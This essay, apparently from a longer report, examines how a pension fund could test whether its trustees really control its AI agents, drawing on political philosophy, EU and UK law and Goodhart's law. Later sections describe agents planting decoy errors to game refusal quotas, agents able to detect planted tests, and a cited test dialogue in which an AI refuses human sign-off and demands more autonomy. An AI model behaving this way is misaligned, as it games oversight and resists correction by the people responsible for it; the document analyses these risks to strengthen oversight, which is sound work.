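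Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself give officials power, since otherwise slaves would have ruled wherever the economy depended on slave labour. He also observed that an occupying army can get an administration to work for it by replacing only the top officials. He thought officials gain power over their political masters largely through expert knowledge and secrecy. Agents that the fund can't do without are therefore most worrying if they also control what the trustees know.

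### Doing without agents

The fund could change its AI supplier every year and still depend entirely on AI. Hirschman described a market in which every firm's product has the same defect. Unhappy customers switch from one firm to another, so each firm gains about as many as it loses and has little reason to fix the defect. Pension funds that move between suppliers whose models share a fault would likewise give those suppliers little reason to fix it.

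Whether the fund could do without its agents therefore needs a separate measure. At half an hour per decision, 1,000 decisions a week take 500 hours. The trustees have 50 hours, so the fund would need about 13 more people working 35 hours a week. If each costs €100,000 a year, that is €1.3 million. At 50,000 decisions a week, the fund would need about 713 more people and €71 million a year, or 14% of all its money.

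That calculation assumes that the fund would keep making every decision, but it could put its money into a share index and stop choosing companies. It would still have to decide which members get early payment. If there are 200 such requests a week, they take 100 hours, which is work for about three people. A fund that keeps those three people and keeps their skills up can survive without agents, though perhaps with lower returns.

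### Models that vanished and models that stay

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. In late June, some major American firms and government agencies got permission to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned with new guardrails and limited access (Harvey, *Fable 5 Is Back, and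 Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, 2026).

Users could cope fairly easily by going back to Anthropic's older models or using a rival's. They had also had little time to become dependent on Fable, which had gone on wide release only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can disappear within hours, but weak evidence about what happens when an organisation loses agents it has relied on for years.

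The customers did not choose this removal. Harvard Law Review describes "a secret letter issued without warning" that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide, and Lawfare calls the action the first enforcement of export controls to limit access to an AI model. By October the government had an unpublished framework for advanced models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called de facto licensing. By the reasoning in *Bowsher*, a supplier has more cause to obey a government that can withdraw its models everywhere than a fund that can cancel one contract.

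In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users objected, some because they had grown attached to the old model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Switching took these users almost no time or money, so one could not have predicted the protest from any of the five parts of replaceability. But attachment only delayed the change, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

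Downloaded models can also take a long time to replace. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees warned American companies about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says their report warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee and House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026) bases those figures on earlier technology such as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. For AI models themselves, the foreword estimates that replacing them "can take months of work".

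Finding where a model is used may be harder than replacing it. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Users of those products may not know that they depend on the model, although a government letter cannot make a downloaded copy unavailable overnight, as happened with Fable. The fund should therefore list every system that uses its agents' model, including software it buys from others, before it estimates the cost of replacing the model.

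### Whether cheap software makes switching cheap

AI can now rewrite large programs in days, as Sumner's conversion of Bun showed, so it should make connecting new agents to a fund's systems cheaper. Suppose it cuts the €1 million cost of setting up the new agents by nine-tenths. The total cost of switching then falls from €4 million to €3.1 million, and the existing agents can do €620,000 of harm a year, rather than €800,000, before replacing them saves money. The improvement is useful but limited, because most of the cost comes from disruption and lost knowledge. The Pentagon had similar difficulties, since people and approvals were expected to take far longer than the software.

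The fund has no test suite like Sumner's. It could instead check whether the new agents would have made its past decisions the same way. But a replacement that matched the old agents perfectly would also copy their faults, so the trustees should first mark the past decisions they now regret.

When software is cheap to rewrite, it is easier to replace one AI with another, but not to work without AI. Working without AI may even become harder if agents keep rewriting the fund's software and no employee understands the result. The outgoing agents also control the handover if they do the rewriting.

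### Switch-over drills

A fund can find out what switching would cost by practising it:

| Drill | What the fund does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Another supplier's agents decide copies of a week's cases, with no effect on the fund | How often the two sets of agents disagree, and which the trustees prefer |
| Cut-over | The other agents take over one kind of decision for a week, and nobody may consult the old ones | Time to the first sound decision, the backlog, and the questions nobody can answer |
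| Week without AI | Staff and trustees do the essential work by hand | How much the fund can do without any agents |

The shadow run is the safest and least demanding drill, because the old agents still do the real work. A cut-over is closer to a dismissal. If switching the whole fund costs €400,000 a month, moving a tenth of its work for a week should cost about €9,000. That is little compared with the €4 million that the fund might otherwise have to guess.

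Staff can make a drill look good by clearing the backlog beforehand or choosing a quiet week, and agents that know the date can write unusually helpful notes. Someone outside the team that works with the agents should therefore pick the date and keep it secret. If the fund learns from a drill that only the old agents know how it handles divorced members' pensions, it should write the procedure down and check it before the next drill.

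Even a surprise drill can miss rare tasks. A drill in a randomly chosen week has about a 2% chance of including a job done in one week of the year, such as calculating the annual pension increase. The fund can test these jobs by giving the replacement agents last year's data and asking them to do the work without seeing the old agents' answers.

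## Criteria already proposed in philosophy and law, and how they combine

A fund that ran every test described so far would have a long list of scores but no rule for deciding whether its trustees are in charge. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have proposed shorter lists of criteria, but for other purposes, such as judging whether a state is legitimate, reducing risk or protecting people from unfair decisions. Each list therefore leaves out something that matters for the trustees.

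### Influence that depends on nobody's goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of what makes a state's power over its citizens legitimate starts from domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes Pettit's condition that "there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without cost. Trustees whose supplier could disable their veto do not meet this condition, even while the veto works.

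Someone can interfere with you without dominating you. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) imagines that you want to stop taking expensive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If he refuses to hand it over on a Friday, he is interfering with you on terms you set. The fund's agents could likewise block a trustee's trade without dominating her, if the board had set the rule they were applying and could change it.

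According to Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, people control a state only if their influence over it is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, and pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Applied to a board, this means roughly the following:

| Requirement | At the fund |
|---|---|
| Individualised | Each trustee has an equal share of influence and can contest a decision alone |
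| Unconditioned | The trustees' influence doesn't depend on the goodwill of the supplier or anyone else |
| Efficacious | Their influence is strong enough to change what the fund does |
| Acceptable direction | It moves the fund towards aims that all five accept |

The second requirement is the most useful addition, because a veto can pass every drill and still exist only as long as the supplier allows it. Pettit also explains why a contract and a right to leave are not enough. People can voluntarily enter a relationship that lets the other side dominate them, and leaving doesn't help if every alternative is just as bad. A fund that can choose among five suppliers is still dominated if all five can rewrite their agents' instructions whenever they like.

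To judge how much influence is enough, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck" test. If people share control of the state equally, someone whose house loses value after a planning decision can see it as bad luck, and has no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will. A pensioner could see a refused claim as bad luck if the refusal applied a public rule that she could contest, but hardly if it resulted from an unexplained software update. The test is hard to turn into a measurement because it concerns whether resentment would be justified, which a survey of pensioners can't establish.

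Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, objects that Pettit promises more than his institutions deliver. The theory requires a direction that everyone accepts, but the institutions guarantee only that policy breaks no rule that everyone accepts. Ingham shows that the weaker guarantee can respond to people's views perversely. In a version for the fund, the agents prefer private loans to shares and shares to bonds, and they must obey only the rules that both of two trustees accept:

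| | First trustee's rules | Second trustee's rules | Shared rule | Agents buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No private loans | No private loans; bonds only | No private loans | Shares |
| After | No private loans | Shares only | None | Private loans |

The second trustee comes to favor the shares that the agents were already buying. She replaces her old rules with a new one, so the two trustees no longer have a rule in common, and the agents switch to loans, which both trustees reject. The board could prevent this particular result by counting what each rule implies, since "shares only" also rules out private loans. But the example shows that trustees can influence an outcome without controlling it.

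### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | How a trustee could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference | The fund ignores her objections by default |
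| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | She has never heard that the swap could require €15 million in cash |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course and carry it out | The work is so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | She only wants the queue empty by Friday |

A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". They distinguish this from a real option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason. This makes their criteria more lenient than a test of authority should be. A trustee who can refuse a new manager only at a cost of €2 million to the fund has a real option in their sense, but she will rarely dare to use it.

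Fitting intentions are necessary for effective oversight but not for authority. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is ineffective because he increases the risk he is supposed to reduce, but he still has genuine authority over admissions.

They define responsibility by the first three conditions, so they summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The formula holds only under that definition, because on Frankfurt's view a person can be responsible for something she couldn't have avoided.

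### Matching ability to authority

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

1. The system has explicit moral limits as well as technical ones, and the AI stays within them. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought not to.
2. The humans and the AI have compatible pictures of each other's abilities and roles. A car is in danger if it and its driver each treat the other as the one driving.
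3. The humans have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Records link each of the AI's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible.

For the third property they adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

The five trustees break this rule because they have authority over 1,000 decisions a week but are able to make only about 100. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a manager has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations.

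The fund could satisfy the rule without giving the trustees any more control. If it left them authority over only 50 decisions and made the supplier answer for the other 950, their ability would exceed their authority. This might be fairer to the trustees, but the agents would decide 95% of cases both formally and in practice. The rule is better for detecting unfair blame than for establishing that humans are in charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call their properties necessary but not sufficient.

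### What the law requires of a reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

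Companies could easily evade Article 22 of the GDPR if a single click counted as human involvement, because they could hire someone to click. The Article 29 Working Party, which then represented Europe's data protection authorities, therefore said in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that human review must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

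In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. For the appeal court, a record of staff review was not enough. It found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualified them to judge the cases.

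In December the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could go unprotected, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could claim to have decided nothing. The fund's agents might therefore be making decisions, legally, even when they only rate claims for fraud. But the Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly, so the ruling doesn't settle how to treat a trustee who studies every file and keeps finding that the agents were right.

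The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that have applied since February 2026. They allow more automated decisions, with safeguards, and treat a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can later specify what counts.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Of these laws, California's comes closest to providing a usable test, but it doesn't say how much time the reviewer needs or whether the other information may come from the same system. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply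 with the rules on automated decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people in charge of a system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions in this list but almost nothing about intentions. They also note that the list covers understanding a system's output but not its input.

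As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package to simplify its technology rules, postponed the high-risk obligations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

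Even when all these rules apply, they will cover only part of the fund's work. If 200 of its 1,000 weekly decisions concern early payments, Article 22 could protect the pensioners in those 200 cases. It would not apply to the other 800, which concern shares and outside managers rather than a person. Gardhouse and colleagues add that AI agents don't necessarily count as high-risk under the Act. They also note that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that fits agents poorly.

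### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approving every decision does not by itself amount to oversight. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process already running. The fund's trustees were a gate under the original rule, when nothing took effect until they approved it, and became a switch under the later rule, when proposals took effect after 24 hours unless someone objected.

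Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is in a position to monitor a process and intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks from AI, and who is systematically prepared to do so. A trustee who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a week without judging anything is a necessary part of the process but does not meet this definition. They conclude that a well-prepared switch, as Article 14 requires, may protect people better than the gate that the wording of Article 22 seems to demand.

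They also see a conflict between approving the work and overseeing it. A person whose approval keeps the work moving becomes part of the operation she is supposed to watch, and she can lose the distance that oversight requires. They suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions and showing the approver where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

But an approver who reads carefully and refuses bad proposals reduces risk too. Baum and Laux can reply that she is doing both jobs at once. That is consistent, but then their argument counts only against careless approval. A gate also has the safer default. If all five trustees fall ill, nothing takes effect under the original rule, while everything does under the 24-hour rule. The fund should therefore keep a gate for decisions it can't reverse, such as suspending early payments, and could use a switch for routine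 trades.

Recent policy documents mostly endorse human control without providing a way to test for it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on AI agents that recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and reversible an action is. The report also recommends more autonomy for agents that prove reliable, but doesn't specify how reliable they must be. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task before working around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026). An experimenter could test both requirements, but the results wouldn't show whether a model's overseers know when to stop it. The "Manchester Compact" that Britain wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 would cover human oversight and independent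 checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but so far it is a proposal for principles and includes no test.

### What the lists leave out

The main lists compare as follows with the criteria for the trustees' authority:

| Criterion | Pettit | Sterz | Cavalcante Siebert | GDPR guidelines | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and refusals take effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
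| Independent information | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Understanding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences are the humans' own | No | No | No | No | No |
| Capacity to review | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Control of ends | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to replace the agents | No | No | No | No | Partly |

All five lists require that the humans can change the result, but none requires that the humans' preferences be their own. The requirement of fitting intentions comes closest, but a trustee can sincerely want to do her job well after a year of flattery has changed her idea of what that involves. Article 14 is marked "partly" in the last row because it covers the power to stop using a system but not whether the user could manage without it.

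### Averages and weakest links

Suppose that 100 of the agents' 1,000 weekly proposals are bad. To stop one, the trustees must recognise it and have a veto that works in that case. Three boards might perform like this:

| Board | Bad proposals it recognises | Objections that work | Average | Weakest link | Bad proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong veto, little information | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 9 |
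| Good information, weak veto | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| Middling on both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25 |

The average gives all three boards the same score, although the third stops nearly three times as many bad proposals as the others. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score, ranks the boards correctly but still overrates the third. The last column multiplies the two percentages, which is right if the veto fails equally often whether or not the trustees recognise a proposal as bad. The lowest score is only an upper limit on what a board would stop. The third board would stop 50 bad proposals if its veto always worked on the ones it recognised, and none if its veto worked only on the ones it missed.

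The average is also a bad guide to what the first board should improve. Adding ten percentage points to either its information or its veto would raise its average by five points. But adding them to information would double the number of bad proposals the board stops, from 9 to 18, while adding them to the veto would raise that number only to 10.

All of these rules give the first two boards the same result, because each treats the two scores alike. In practice, the board with the strong veto could object to everything, stopping 90 bad proposals along with 810 good ones. That makes sense if a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. The well-informed board can't do this. It can warn the regulator or the fund's members, so its influence depends on whether anyone else acts.

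The well-informed board may also not stay well informed, because trustees who can't change anything have little reason to keep reading. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. The experiment measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not what they knew.

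### Necessary criteria, substitutes and conflicts

Some criteria are necessary for authority over any decision. The trustees' choice must affect the outcome, they must know the consequences that would change their minds, and their wishes must not be the agents' work. A high score on one of these can't make up for the absence of another. Other criteria can substitute for one another, but only for some kinds of decision:

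| What the trustees need | Ways to get it | Where the second way fails |
|---|---|---|
| A means of stopping bad results | A veto, or dismissing the agents | One ruinous trade, because dismissal comes too late |
| Grounds for trusting a proposal | Understanding it, or a long track record | A ten-year swap, which has no record yet |
| Reach over many decisions | Reading each one, or setting rules and checking samples | A pensioner who needs a correct answer in her own case |

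The fund can therefore take the best score within each row and then the worst score across the rows. Using only the first two rows, this gives

authority = min(max(veto, dismissal), max(understanding, track record)).

Suppose the board scores 0.2 for its veto, 0.8 for dismissal, 0.3 for understanding and 0.9 for the agents' track record. For routine payments, its authority is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. For the swap, dismissal and the track record don't count, so its authority is the smaller of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.2. A single score for the whole board would be misleading, because the same trustees can have genuine authority over the payments but only ceremonial authority over the swap.

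The scores are also less comparable than they look. A veto score might be the share of objections that succeed and an understanding score the share of quiz questions answered correctly, so 0.3 on one is not necessarily worse than 0.4 on the other. It is even harder to score whether the trustees' wishes are their own. The fund should treat that as a separate condition and publish the individual scores beside any total.

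Some criteria also conflict. Trustees who spend time practising without AI have less time for review. Giving each trustee a veto would make her influence as individual as possible, but one trustee could then block a manager whom the other four wanted. Pettit rejects individual vetoes for citizens as infeasible. A right to a prompt hearing before the whole board would give a lone objector some influence without letting her overrule the others.

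Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions can have the same mixed effect. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make people more attentive, but warn that someone who must file a report after every override may let doubtful proposals through to avoid writing one. The fund could ask for reports on a random sample of both approvals and refusals, so that refusing a proposal doesn't create more paperwork than approving it.

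## Which signs of authority can be faked

A fund that publishes scores for its trustees' authority gives people a reason to raise the scores, which is usually easier than giving the trustees more authority. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. He warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now apply this warning, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that somebody is trying to improve.

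### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can spoil a measure of human oversight:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | The fund promotes the reviewer with the best test score, and she does worse the next year |
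| Extremal | The measure works in the ordinary range but not at the extremes | A board that refuses 5% of proposals may be more careful than one that refuses 1%, but a board that refuses 60% may just be deadlocked |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for | Software locks the "approve" button for three minutes, so review times rise but attention doesn't |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | An agent leaves obvious mistakes in its files so that reviewers feel vigilant |

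The regressional kind affects even honest people. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of bad proposals on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the fund tests each reviewer with 20 known errors. A reviewer who catches 16 scores 80%, but her true rate is probably about 64%. Testing with more known errors would narrow the gap, but some gap will remain with any imperfect measure.

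The adversarial kind is closest to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

Aiming at a measure can waste effort or even make results worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, high scores are only somewhat misleading. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with worse results. Faking produces huge errors, because a board with no authority can score 100%. The fund should therefore be more suspicious of a perfect score than of a good one.

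### Ceremony and deception

Measures can lose their meaning even if nobody cheats. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many procedures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and money by doing so. The work often follows other rules. Close inspection would expose the difference, so organisations keep the procedures and the work apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Hospitals, for example, pay attention to whether they treated patients but avoid information on how many they cured. Inspection becomes a ceremony in which outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept what they see at face value.

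Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and committed staff make things work behind the scenes. An inspection casts public doubt on that assumption, so it can damage morale. Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony mainly where results are hard to judge. An education, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. Oversight is also hard to judge, because a year without a disaster may be due to good trustees or good luck.

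The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1999) that political demands for accountability exceed what audits can deliver, and that audits often change the organisations they examine in unintended ways. His later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing keeps growing despite this criticism partly because producing an audit trail shapes the outlook of the people who do it. Trustees who must log a reason for every approval may similarly come to see keeping the log as their job.

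Potemkin oversight exists for show. Its reviewers, buttons and records control nothing. The name comes from a story, probably apocryphal, that in 1787 Governor Potemkin put up painted villages along the Dnieper so that Catherine the Great would see prosperity from her barge. *AI agents and painted facades* applies the story to agents that write fake tests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses a similar term, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. That definition does not require anyone to intend the deception.

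### Who gains from faking

The easiest way for an organisation to convince its regulator and customers that people are in charge is to add a person whose decisions make no difference. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems in which humans are there "to check a box", because nobody built the system to take account of their judgment. They want organisations to give a substantive argument that their arrangement produces effective control. *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, an online discussion of their paper, adds that an organisation that really oversees its AI should be able to explain how. Requiring an explanation is a useful minimum, since a fund that can't list the mistakes its trustees should catch is probably not catching them. But the explanation can be faked, because a consultant could write a good one for a fund whose trustees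 catch nothing.

A reviewer who approves requests only to clear the queue deceives her employer and may also mislead the agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission to act, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Agents that learn from approvals could mistake a tired reviewer's clicks for her wishes.

An agent that gains from being trusted may not have to lie. In a test dialogue in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI model decides which of 412,000 documents are legally privileged, meaning a party can withhold them from the other side. When the model is told that a human might soon have to sign off on every decision, it refuses to comply. It argues that human review changes little because reviewers agree with it 99.1% of the time, and it asks for a written commitment to extend its autonomy.

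Reviewers who read nothing could also produce 99.1% agreement. Even if the reviewers were careful, the remaining 0.9% would be about 3,700 documents. Rubber-stamping lets the decisions of an agent seeking independence go through, and it creates a record that can be used to argue for ending review. A high approval rate can suit the organisation, the reviewer and the agent even if none of them conspire.

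### A quota for refusals

Suppose a regulator decides that the trustees approve too much, and requires them to refuse at least 5% of proposals. Of the agents' 1,000 weekly proposals, 100 are bad, and the trustees now refuse only ten, all of them bad. They could respond in several ways:

| What happens | Proposals | Refusals | Bad proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 |
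| Trustees find 40 more bad proposals | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 |
| Trustees refuse 40 trivial proposals | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 10 |
| Agents add 43 proposals for the trustees to refuse | 1,043 | 53 (5%) | 10 |

In the third row, the trustees turn down new stationery and changes of meeting room, and the agents can propose them again next week. The fourth row is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If the agents' developer trained them to satisfy boards, and boards like catching mistakes, the agents could learn to include mistakes for boards to catch, even without a plan to deceive anyone. At three minutes a file, the trustees would spend over two hours a week refusing these decoys.

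Weighting refusals by money would keep trustees from raising the refusal rate much by refusing trivial proposals, but agents could still raise it by submitting absurd ones. Suppose the week's proposals are worth €50 million and the ten real refusals are worth €500,000, or 1%. Adding and refusing 40 trivial proposals of €500 each raises the rate only to 1.04%, while adding and refusing one absurd proposal to spend €5 million raises it to 10%.

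The quota also works badly with good agents. If only 20 proposals in 1,000 were bad, a board that caught all 20 would still have to refuse 30 good ones to meet the quota of 50.

Even without a quota, the override rate can change for irrelevant reasons. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts graded the same student work with the same recommendations. Experts who believed the recommendations came from an AI were more inclined to compensate for harsh ones than those who believed they came from a person. A fund might therefore raise its override rate just by changing the label on its proposals.

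The share of bad proposals that the trustees stop is a better measure, but decoys can inflate that too. If the 43 decoys count as bad, the fourth row's score rises from 10% to 37% (53 of 143). It also helps to look at what the agents propose next. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that software let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An approach that the trustees rule out should disappear from later proposals, whereas refusing a decoy has no effect on them.

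### Other indicators

The other common indicators are also better evidence that authority is ceremonial than that it is genuine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers in armed conflicts who spent as little as twenty seconds approving an AI targeting system's outputs, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. A person can read only about eighty words in that time, so such a short review is strong evidence that the officer was not careful. A long review time is weak evidence of care, because a trustee can leave a file open without reading it.

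Written reasons used to take some effort to fake, because it was hard to write anything specific about a file without reading it. A language model can now write a different, plausible paragraph for each of 1,000 files. The fund would learn more by waiting a week and asking the trustee to say, without her notes, which fact would have changed her mind.

A board can raise its score on comprehension tests by leaking the questions, testing only simple proposals, or having its best-informed trustee take the test for everyone. The other four trustees would still not understand the swap they are voting on.

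A stop button that passes a drill may work only in drills. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a click can record a person's approval without controlling what the software does. It recommends tracing an action from approval to the lasting change it makes, and checking what happens after a rejection, cancellation, edit or timeout.

The number of information sources is easy to inflate with dashboards that use the same data. If the errors of ten dashboards have an average correlation of 0.8, the dashboards together provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent sources.

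A replacement plan can name a supplier that has never seen the fund's data, and it covers only the agents the fund knows about. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, and only one in five had a process for retiring them. The figures are rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, someone submits a proposal they know is bad and records whether the reviewer stops it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends measuring whether people detect such errors, because the mere presence of an approval button proves little. Anthropic used this method on its paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

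Airports have used planted errors for over twenty years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she notices it, and a message then identifies the picture as artificial. Each screener gets a running score and regular practice.

The practice matters because people often overlook rare things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in crowded pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Planting errors may therefore improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. This also means that a test with many planted errors will overstate how well the trustees would do if the tests stopped.

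Airport screening also shows the limits of this method. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew how checkpoints worked, so ordinary smugglers would probably have succeeded less often. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Projected images could not have exposed the failed search, because they test only the person watching the X-ray screen. Similarly, a planted proposal tests whether a trustee notices a bad file, but not whether her refusal takes effect.

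A similar test can check whether reviewers notice when an AI becomes less reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

If the AI was always wrong in the last stage, the physicians must have overridden it in more than half the cases to score 58%. Yet only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. Reviewers can apparently override an AI often without realising that it has become useless.

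The trial also counts against Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that people form their own view before they see the AI's. Physicians who did this scored 52% in the last stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. However, the trial used only one laboratory task, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

### Making tests harder to fake

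Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The agents are harder to surprise, because they run the queue and would notice a proposal that none of them wrote. They could then warn the trustees or mark the file as unusual. The tester should therefore insert planted proposals after the files leave the agents, and make sure that no planted proposal takes effect even if a trustee approves it.

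A fund that chooses its own testers can choose lenient ones, and Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that it will want to, so its members or regulator could choose them instead. Outsiders may also question what insiders take for granted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't secretly work against their developers. The reviewers objected that the company had asserted the quality of its human oversight without demonstrating it. They also warned that if AI helps write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI, that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

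Faking costs more when the board can't predict which indicator the regulator will check. Suppose faking any one of seven indicators costs €10,000 a quarter, while giving the trustees enough time and help to do well on all seven costs €50,000. If the regulator always checks the same indicator, the board can fake it for €10,000. If the regulator picks one at random after the quarter ends, a board that wants to be sure of passing has to fake all seven for €70,000, so doing the job properly is €20,000 cheaper. This advantage disappears if one AI system can cheaply fake most of the indicators at once.

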